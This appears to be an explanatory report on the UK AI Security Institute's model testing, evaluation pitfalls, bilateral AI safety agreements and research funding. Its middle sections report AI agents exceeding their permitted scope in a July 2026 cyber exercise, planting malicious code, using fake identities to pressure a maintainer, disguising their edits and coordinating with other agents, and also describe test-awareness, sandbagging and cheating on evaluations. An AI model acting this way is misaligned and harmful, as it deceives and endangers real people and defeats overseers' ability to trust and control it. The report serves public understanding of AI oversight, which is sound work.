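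A voluntary agreement lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A few months later Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

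Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or access to the source code.

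However, the law is designed for checking compliance, which usually starts with documents, and it is less suited to a quick look at a model two weeks before launch. It is also less clear how far the law applies when a company uses a model only internally and never sells it in Europe.

### One test from start to finish

The institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates the process. Anthropic provided the model under its voluntary arrangement with the institute. The testers then chose their tasks, which included capture-the-flag puzzles and "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network, like Zero Energy. It requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to taking it over entirely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours.

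To run a test, testers connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and shows it the results, because a model on its own only produces text. They also limit how much computing it may use. A model can succeed once and fail the next time on the same task, so they repeat the test. For example, they gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones.

Testers can grade a range fairly easily by counting the steps a model completes. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22, as appsecadventures reported. It was the first model to finish. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the institute had recorded only complete takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero and looked harmless, even though it completed half the steps on average.

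In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that the model's skill doubled, even though its completions of The Last Ones rose from three to six. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since no model had solved that range before.

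After grading, the testers tell the developer what they found. A developer can't easily remove a model's general hacking skill, but it can limit who gets the model, and Anthropic had already called Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. Weak safeguards are easier to fix. The testers report a weakness privately, the developer changes the protection, and the testers try again. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), for example, OpenAI reported that the American hub found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company fixed them within one business day.

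Finally, the institute decides what to publish. It released its results on Mythos Preview the same month, with success rates and a description of the range. It leaves out details that would help an attacker, and for many models it publishes nothing under the model's own name. When Raconteur profiled it, the institute had tested 22 models but published only two detailed evaluations. It has published more since, but readers still see mainly the results it chose to release and can't tell whether these are typical.

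### Inspect

Many of these tests run on Inspect, software that UK AISI wrote and released as open source in spring 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model works on each one, and a "scorer" that grades the result. For a capture-the-flag challenge, the dataset would hold the puzzles and their hidden texts. The solver would give the model its instructions and tools and let it work through many rounds, and the scorer would check whether its answer matched the hidden text.

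The parts are separate, so a tester can swap in another model and keep everything else the same. This makes comparisons fairer, and a new hub doesn't have to write its own software. The institute has since released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, tools for building sandboxes and a program called Inspect Scout for analysing the long records that agents produce.

Essays and advice have no hidden reference answer to match, so Inspect can use a second model to grade them. This is quick and cheap but adds the second model's errors to the score. In July 2025 UK AISI published a statistical framework for checking how reliable these AI graders are. Inspect also doesn't check whether a task is worth using, so two hubs that run the same bad test in it will get the same misleading result.

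### Open-weight models and persuasion

Two other British studies address questions that testing a single model cannot answer. The first estimated how long it takes for open models, which anyone can download, to match the cyber skills of the best closed models. The institute tested leading models of both kinds and matched each open model to an earlier closed model with similar performance. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

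Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as it takes a skill to get from closed models to open-weight ones. While only closed models have the skill, developers can watch for misuse and cut off users' access. Once an open-weight model has it, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

Open models may be as far behind in skill as before, even though the gap in months has shrunk, because the leading models are improving faster. When the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months was worth about one doubling. At a doubling time of five months, a lag of 4 to 7 months is also worth about one doubling. This calculation is rough, since the two trends may not be based on the same tasks, but defenders get less warning either way.

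The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 77,000 participants in total. People gave their views on a political issue, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and gave their views again. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

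Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than increasing a model's size or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by including a lot of information in their replies. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

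Someone who wants to sway an election may therefore not need the largest model, and a hub that monitors only the biggest developers could miss such attempts. The experiments probably overstate the effect on real voters, though, because the participants had agreed to a political conversation with a machine, which most people would end after a sentence or two.

### Where testing goes wrong

The most common problem is lack of time. When the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. Short tests tend to make safeguards look stronger than they are, because testers who find no weakness in a week might have found one with more time. Better safeguards make this problem worse, because each search takes longer while the developer's launch date stays the same.

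Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Testers normally cap the computing power an agent may use, partly to save money. UK AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable the agents seemed, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. A doubling time of five months therefore partly reflects how much the testers were willing to spend. Testers should report the computing budget alongside a low score, because a criminal group or a foreign state might spend more.

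Another difficulty is that a model may realise it is being tested. In April 2026 the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows this much could behave well only until the test ends. It could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

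In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the answer by a shortcut gets full marks without showing the skill the test is meant to measure, which is one reason testers read transcripts as well as scores. An agent can produce more text in a night than a person can read in a week, so the institute has built software to point readers to the important parts.

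### The July 2026 runs on the live internet

The institute's most serious failure happened during a routine cyber test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet to let them download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

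Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent real people messages carrying malicious files, and one left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left behind.

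The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents hadn't escaped from their sandbox, since the testers had given them internet access. But AISI admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that human vigilance had stopped attacks that no technical barrier would have stopped.

The activity began on 25 July, when nobody was watching the agents. The institute noticed it on the 28th, after its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

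The institute gave several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's scope to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. However, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so bad instructions only partly explain the behaviour.

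Nine of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5 went wrong, about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do such things elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what another agent had left behind, and ordinary customers never get the model in this configuration.

It is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the institute's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). If it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the case is weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive real people. That would be only slightly comforting, since an agent that can't tell a real person from a simulated one can still do real damage.

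The institute said it would tighten internet access, monitor tests as they run and check that tasks can be solved in the intended way. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In September it reported a new test that keeps any attack inside a simulation. In that test, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The new test is less realistic, and a model may notice that the internet around it is fake, but a hub that exists to protect the public can't keep involving the public in its tests.

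### How findings reach ministers

Most of the institute's findings reach ministers through private briefings. A rare public example is the four-page letter of 29 November 2026 from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Burnham asked them to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and discussed it with a committee of MPs on 30 November.

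The directors said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human involvement. They thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months".

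The letter draws on three years of the institute's own tests, but its most striking figures come from the companies. Anthropic reported that in August its Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's list prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

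ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on internal company data, that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, far more than people can supervise. The directors warned that companies would have to rely on other AI systems to do the checking, and that those systems' mistakes could carry over into the next generation of models even without full automation.

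These figures show that companies use AI heavily in research, but they are weaker evidence that the research is speeding up. Six days of agent work can include many failed attempts, and OpenAI's agents still needed human help with more than half of the tasks that took several hours. List prices are also a poor measure of the work's value. METR's estimate addresses speed more directly, but outsiders can't check the data behind it.

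The directors acknowledged much of this and described their conclusions as conjecture. They said they did not know when or by how much progress would accelerate, although it could happen as early as 2027. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

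The letter also exposed a weakness in pre-deployment testing. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A hub that first tests a model shortly before launch could learn about its abilities long after the company has started using it to develop the next one. The directors promised draft voluntary standards within weeks for monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research and risk management.

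Burnham quickly announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the companies to work with the institute on the standards. But the institute now has to criticise companies for their secrecy while depending on them for models and data. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had already described it in October as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

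Members of Parliament have found the institute harder to reach. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July.

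## What bilateral agreements on AI safety research contain

When two governments want their hubs to work together, they usually publish a short text. The first one between the UK and Canada, from May 2024, has fewer than 500 words. Ministers name the hubs, list subjects for them to work on and leave the details to their staff. Some of these texts are MoUs and others have titles such as "partnership" or "joint statement", but the title makes little difference.

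The verbs in an agreement show how much each side has promised. If a minister writes that a hub "will share" something, the other side can later ask for it. A minister who writes "intend to" or "aim to" promises only an effort, and one who writes "explore" promises only a conversation, which a single meeting would satisfy.

### What each clause lets the hubs do

Ministers sign the agreements and the hubs carry them out. Britain's technology secretary and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the UK–US MoU on 1 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Although researchers at two hubs can talk to each other without a minister's signature, an agreement gives them permission to spend working time on a foreign partner's problems and a named team at the partner hub that ought to reply.

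AI developers are not parties to these agreements. A hub can therefore offer its partner methods, staff and its own results, but not an unreleased model that belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI. Some agreements also predate one of the hubs. Canada's hub opened six months after the first UK–Canada text. The Australian institute was still "being established" when ministers signed the UK–Australia MoU, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

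The UK–US MoU has the broadest clause on information sharing. According to the official summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and contracts. The contractual limits could restrict a lot of sharing, because a developer that gives UK AISI access to an unreleased model will normally expect confidentiality. UK AISI may therefore need the developer's consent before it shares its findings with the US institute. To test such a model together, each institute will probably need its own arrangement with the developer.

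The information clause is still useful within those limits. Hubs publish some of their finished work, but a partner can learn as much from a draft test or one that turned out to measure the wrong thing. The clause gives staff a reason to send such material abroad and protects them if someone later questions it.

Joint research clauses let two teams divide up a problem instead of both solving it. The British and American institutes planned to collaborate on technical safety research, and the British and Australian institutes planned to collaborate on ways to measure, test and manage risks. Neither government summary names a project or a deadline. The first UK–Canada text was more specific. Under it, the two hubs intended to work with the American one on "Systemic AI Safety", which means protecting the parts of society where people use AI.

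Only the UK–US MoU sets a minimum number of joint tests, which is one exercise on a publicly accessible model. Using a public model avoids the problem with contracts because each hub can obtain it independently. The two institutes also planned a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes, which would let them split a long list of tests.

Staff exchanges pass on knowledge that nobody writes down, such as how to spot a cheating agent in a long transcript. But someone has to pay the visitor's salary, and the host may have to give a foreigner security clearance. This is probably one reason governments often promise only to explore exchanges.

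Public announcements and press coverage can make promises of personnel exchanges sound firmer than they are. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* listed "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities, although the two governments had agreed only to explore them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the UK–Australia MoU would "open the door" to exchanges, but IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* described the deal as "providing for" them. The Australian overview does not mention exchanges.

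Standards clauses cover what happens after hubs agree on how to measure something. A hub can't issue an international standard by itself, but two hubs that have tried out a method together can take a joint proposal to the committee that writes the standard, with evidence that the method works in more than one laboratory.

Arrangements for confidential material depend on the partner. The UK and Canada can use the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Norway is not a member, so the British and Norwegian ministers chose to route testing practice that relates to cybersecurity through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Norway's National Security Authority. Australia is a member, but neither government's public summary of the UK–Australia MoU mentions a channel for sensitive reports.

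None of the published texts and summaries sets aside money for joint work. The nearest thing to funding is a promise in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) that UK AISI "will share" its priority access to Britain's public supercomputers with the Canadian hub for their joint research. This was the most concrete promise in any of the four agreements, because supercomputer time is scarce and the British hub was offering some of its own. The two countries had already published an MoU on AI computing in January 2024 (UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024)). Research grants come through separate arrangements such as the Alignment Project.

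The UK–Norway statement, which the Cabinet Office published on 12 November 2026, contains the clearest disclaimer of legal force. It "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law", and cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and "available resources". If Norway had no staff available, it could stop cooperating without breaching the statement.

### The four agreements compared

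The table compares the four agreements, with a separate column for the UK–Canada renewal. The UK–US and UK–Australia columns follow the governments' own summaries.

| Clause | UK–US (April 2024) | UK–Canada (May 2024) | UK–Canada renewal (October 2026) | UK–Australia (May 2026) | UK–Norway (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual verb | "intend to" | Mostly "will" | "will", but "exploring" for staff and tests | "aim to" | "committed to explore" |
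| Information | All activities, within laws and contracts | Testing expertise; work on standards | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods | Capabilities, risks and testing practice | Capabilities, risks and testing practice |
| Joint research | Technical safety research | "Systemic AI Safety", with the US | No programme named | Measuring, testing and managing risks | No programme named |
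| Joint tests | At least one, on a public model | Not mentioned | Coordinated evaluations, to explore | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Staff exchanges | To explore | Measures to enable secondments | To explore | Possible, in the UK account only | Not mentioned |
| Standards | International standards for testing | Regular exchange of information | Interoperable security standards | International best practice for testing | Opportunities to identify |
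| Sensitive material | Subject to laws and contracts | Not mentioned | Five Eyes channels | Not mentioned | National cyber agencies, for cybersecurity |
| Money or computing | Not mentioned | Access to British supercomputers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Subject to "available resources" |

Some entries are weaker commitments than their wording suggests. The UK–Norway statement lists "strengthening cooperation" between UK AISI and its partner, AI Norway, but only as one of the "potential areas" that ministers commit to explore. The list also covers subjects other than AI safety, such as computing infrastructure, semiconductors and closer ties between the two countries' military AI units.

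The UK–Australia MoU is narrower, covering only the two institutes' field. It followed a 2024 MoU on online safety, which covered subjects including illegal content, child safety and the harms of generative AI. The British announcement of the newer agreement emphasised cyberattacks, while the Australian overview covers risks from AI systems more generally. If the two governments expect different things from the agreement, the institutes will have to resolve the difference between themselves.

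### The UK–Canada renewal in detail

The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. It is the only one of the four agreements with two published versions, so it shows how governments can revise such a text after two years. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets priorities in standards, information sharing and technical cooperation.

In 2024 Britain and Canada promised to update each other regularly on their separate work on standards. They now plan to develop "interoperable" security standards together, so that each country can recognise good practice in the other. If both countries published interoperable standards for protecting a model's weights against theft, for example, a developer that met the British standard shouldn't have to start from scratch in Canada. The governments also want to identify priorities for common international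 standards, but they have not named a first standard or said which body would write it.

The biggest addition is probably the use of "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The 2024 text has no route for secret or sensitive information. Both governments already use these channels for intelligence, so only their use for AI security is new. If British testers found that a model could break into a type of control system that Canadian power companies use, they could not safely send the details by ordinary email. A secure channel lets them warn Canada before the operators have fixed the weakness.

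The word "appropriate" lets each government decide what it sends. The text also doesn't specify who at the Canadian hub may read such a report; that depends on the rules for secret information.

The third priority includes regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methods and best practice, which could be very useful in day-to-day work. For example, if Canadian testers hear early that a tight cap on computing power makes agents look weaker, they can avoid publishing a score that is too low. They might have heard this under the 2024 text too, but the governments had promised regular exchanges only on standards.

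The renewal also drops or weakens some of the 2024 terms. In 2024 the two governments said they "will put measures in place" for professional exchanges and secondments. In 2026 they are only "exploring staff exchanges", which suggests that no such scheme was running yet. The renewal omits the offer of British supercomputer time and the joint programme with the American hub. In 2024 the governments also promised to work towards a full MoU on AI safety. The renewal cites the 2024 partnership and a broader 2025 partnership on growth and innovation as its foundations, but no such MoU.

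The governments have strengthened the parts of the agreement that mainly require staff to talk to each other and weakened those that require them to share people or computers. Some of this may have harmless reasons. Canada may no longer need British computers, and research on society's defences may continue under the renewal's promise to share lessons on "domestic resilience".

The title changed too, from a partnership on the "science of AI safety" to one on "AI security". The political setting had also changed, and Canada had its own reasons for wanting closer ties with Britain that autumn. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened like-minded ministers on AI safety on 18 September 2026. Three days later, at the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a call for control of frontier AI models.

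### Germany, France and Norway

Canada and Norway also have an agreement, which followed a meeting between Solomon and the Norwegian digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, on 19 February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) lists "potential areas" that the ministers "committed to explore". The UK–Norway statement, made nine months after that meeting, uses the same formula, so Norwegian officials may have reused it. One line of the Canadian list covers safety, mentioning frontier models with safety as a design principle and "broader safety initiatives". Most of the rest covers computing, commercial ties and the wider use of AI.

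In a 2026 joint statement, the UK and Germany made a firmer written promise than the one between the UK and Australia. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* names UK AISI and a German AI Safety and Security Institute. Both countries "will share best practice" on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise between their teams.

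The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, pointed out that cooperation with Britain has to respect the powers that EU law gives to the EU's AI Office. A German hub can't hand those powers, or presumably the information obtained with them, to a British partner. To get information from the AI Office, a British hub will need an arrangement with the EU.

France and Germany announced a partnership on AI security and development on 17 July 2026. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that the partnership is meant to complement EU and UN frameworks, and that the two countries already had projects under way to gain a shared voice in the global AI market. That aim is partly commercial, as is much of the Canada–Norway statement, which also covers reducing strategic dependence on foreign technology.

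British ministers had a similar motive. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the US and China dominate, Reuters reported. Such a partner gives a small hub some technical help and gives its government an ally in disputes over who sets the rules.

These joint statements, like the UK–Norway statement, need no ratification, so the governments could start acting on them at once. Saying that such a statement is in force means little more than that both governments still want to cooperate.

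### The US technology deal

The US and the UK followed their 2024 MoU with the Technology Prosperity Deal, which they signed on 18 September 2025 during President Trump's state visit and which also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. One clause concerns US CAISI and UK AISI. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership.

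The new focus is clear from the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, under which the hubs are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They would work towards best practice in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange talent. The clause on the hubs includes no joint test and doesn't use the word "safety".

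The deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can leave, but it must give 180 days' notice if the two can't agree on a date. The most important condition is that the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement, so cooperation between two teams of AI testers came to depend on tariff talks.

This caused trouble within three months, when officials confirmed on 15 December 2025 that the US had suspended its technology deal with the UK. British officials said Washington had pressed for concessions on trade outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that the British government wanted to resume talks quickly. The notice period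 did not help, because the US had paused the deal without formally leaving it.

Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as partial and the deal's future as uncertain. As of late October 2026, it is safest to treat the deal as signed but not fully in operation.

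The 2024 MoU took effect immediately, according to Akin Gump's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024), and its published summary contains no trade condition. The 2025 deal was not intended to affect existing agreements, so suspending it should not have affected the 2024 MoU. The two hubs kept working together after the suspension and published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 seven months later, in July 2026.

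### Promises and results

The UK–US MoU has the clearest results. In it, the two institutes promised at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. Their test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 was more ambitious because it required access from the developer. Their test of Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is closer to the original wording. The promise therefore looks fulfilled, although the institutes might have run both tests without a signed agreement.

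Their record on staff exchanges is harder to judge. The institutes agreed to explore them in April 2024, and "exchanging talent" was still listed as future work in September 2025. Some staff may have moved in between, but the governments didn't mention an existing scheme when they had a good opportunity to do so.

The results of the first UK–Canada agreement are less visible. In the renewal, the governments praised their "strong existing collaboration" but mentioned only one joint product, a June 2026 call for organisations to act on AI-related cyber risks. They issued it through the Five Eyes cyber security partnership, so it was not specific to the two hubs. They named no joint test, paper or secondment from the first two years of the UK–Canada partnership. Private exchanges may well have happened, and such work can be valuable without being made public, but governments that want to renew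 an agreement have good reason to mention its successes.

An observer could easily give an MoU too much credit. For example, Australian public money was already supporting the UK-led Alignment Project by February 2026, three months before UK and Australian ministers signed their MoU in Canberra. This funding was a real result of cooperation between the two countries, but the MoU can't have caused it. The new institute was still hiring staff and getting organised in May, so a shortage of joint papers by the end of the year would be weak evidence about the agreement's effect. The UK–Norway statement, signed in November, is too recent to judge.

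More time may not make the vaguer texts easier to judge. The Canadian and Norwegian ministers set no deadline and named no product, so it isn't clear what would count as failure. The Technology Prosperity Deal does set deadlines, with a ministerial working group due within six months and a formal review within twelve, but both periods start only when the deal becomes operative, which depends on the trade talks.

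### For and against binding agreements

The main argument for informal texts is that governments can sign them quickly. The UK and US signed their MoU five months after announcing their institutes. A treaty would have taken longer, since legislatures normally have to consider it and lawyers would have argued over every clause. Hubs also needed to start before they knew which tests would matter. Capture-the-flag puzzles that the best models could not solve in 2024 were of little use two years later, and a treaty that prescribed them would have become outdated too.

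Informality also makes it easier to change direction. The UK and Canada used a short announcement to move from systemic safety to security standards and Five Eyes reporting. Informality may also help build trust, because a hub that can stop sharing at any time takes little risk when it sends a first draft or a minor finding. If the partner handles this well, the hub can send something more sensitive next time. A legal duty to share everything from the start might lead officials to write less down.

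Critics can reply that a government can drop these promises as easily as it made them. The 2024 MoU has survived a change of government in each country and two changes of name at the American hub, but the worst disruptions between Britain and the US have come from governments that stayed in office. The Trump administration both signed and suspended the technology deal. In September 2026, it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the request was meant to ensure the models were secure before partners received them.

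The administration then changed its mind within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed this. If the report is right, good relations between the countries may have helped, but nothing suggests that anyone in Washington felt bound by the MoU.

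A binding version of the same MoU would not have prevented the request, because the MoU covers what the two institutes share with each other, and the dispute was about what private companies could send to London. Britain would have needed a treaty that guaranteed its testers access to American models, and the US government would be unlikely to sign one while it treats those models as security assets. For ordinary hub work, such as comparing methods and lending staff, a treaty would mostly add delay.

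Governments could make informal agreements more useful without making them binding by naming a first project, setting a date for it and publishing the results, except for anything sensitive. They could also keep the hubs out of trade deals. The suspended technology deal requires a formal review of progress every year, which is worth copying. The public versions of the four hub agreements include no such review.

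## How governments fund safety research across borders

Governments pay for joint research mainly through grants. The clearest example is the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that UK AISI launched in July 2025. Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia back it, along with philanthropies, venture capital firms and four American technology companies. UK AISI promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but in August it told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

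### Why a hub pays outside researchers

Alignment raises questions in mathematics, economics and cognitive science that UK AISI's hundred or so technical staff could not cover alone. A grant pays for professors in those fields to spend some of their time on these questions.

AI companies have alignment teams too, but these tend to try similar things. When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI in 2023, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave his post as the institute's chief scientist, he called that belief "a bad take". He argued that some research does need full access to the newest models, but that people at AI companies easily come to see it as the research that matters, partly because of groupthink.

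Irving had a reason to think this, since he was about to start an independent research organisation, but OpenAI agrees with much of it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) concedes that AI labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and adds that outside research would matter most if today's dominant methods failed to scale as expected.

### UK AISI's earlier grants

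UK AISI started with smaller grants. It announced its first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, at the Seoul summit and ran it with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, 20 projects won seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. The grantees study how to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport as AI spreads through them. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) also mentions plans for a second phase of funding.

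The Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, offering £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain or abroad (AISI's *Grants*). Applicants submitted a short outline, and institute researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans. The Alignment Project kept this procedure, raised the usual maximum to £1 million, brought in other funders and let companies apply.

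### Who sets the questions and who may apply

AISI's Alignment Project fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Its first partners included the Canadian AISI and CIFAR, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026, Australia's institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller funders had joined.

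UK AISI built the research agenda around two questions: how to prevent an AI system from taking dangerous actions even when it tries to, and how to design systems that don't try. The agenda lists a longer set of problems under these questions, many of them about debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge claims too difficult to check alone. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post introducing the agenda, warned readers not to take the level of detail as a ranking, because much of it reflected what the institute's teams and their collaborators had worked on so far.

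Seven outside advisers, including Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, help guide the fund, but one hub largely chose the questions. The other funders could influence the outcome later because each could score full applications by its own criteria.

Researchers in any country could apply to UK AISI's Alignment Project if they passed financial and legal checks. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation receiving the grant, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI expected to pair them with an organisation that would manage the money. AISI warned in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that British subsidy law could exclude some businesses that had received more than £315,000 in public grants over three financial years.

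### How the institute chose projects

Applicants first submitted an outline of their problem, planned results and budget, in no more than 1,200 words in total. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed five tests that every outline had to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). It shortlisted 101. The institute had planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, which would have meant reading up to a million words in that time.

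Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to work on its plan and budget with a "research sponsor", a scientist from the institute. The sponsor did not sit on the final panel, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped write. Sixty projects won funding.

An applicant therefore had about a 7% chance of success at the start and about a 60% chance after reaching the shortlist. Most of the selection happened at the outline stage, when reviewers had the least information. This may have hurt newcomers from other fields most, since a few hundred words leave little room to explain an unfamiliar idea. The institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

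### How the funders combine their money

The Alignment Project works more like a shared application system than a single pooled fund. UK AISI uses a standard, non-negotiable contract for the projects it funds, but other funders may set their own terms, according to AISI's *How to apply*. Universities and non-profits normally receive grants, while companies may receive venture capital, which is investment in exchange for a stake in the firm.

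UK AISI recommended project lengths of four to six months for work it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. The shorter period may reflect the government's annual budgets. Limits on publication also depend on the funder, and a company with private investors may have to keep some results confidential. Grantees own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it.

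This design lets governments and companies join without agreeing on one contract. For example, Australia's institute can support the fund without negotiating with Anthropic over who owns a discovery. But the public gets less from some projects than others, because both a grant for an open mathematical paper and an investment in a start-up's product can count as support for alignment research.

UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress. A large university can easily cover a month's salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends, which is awkward in a field where people change jobs often.

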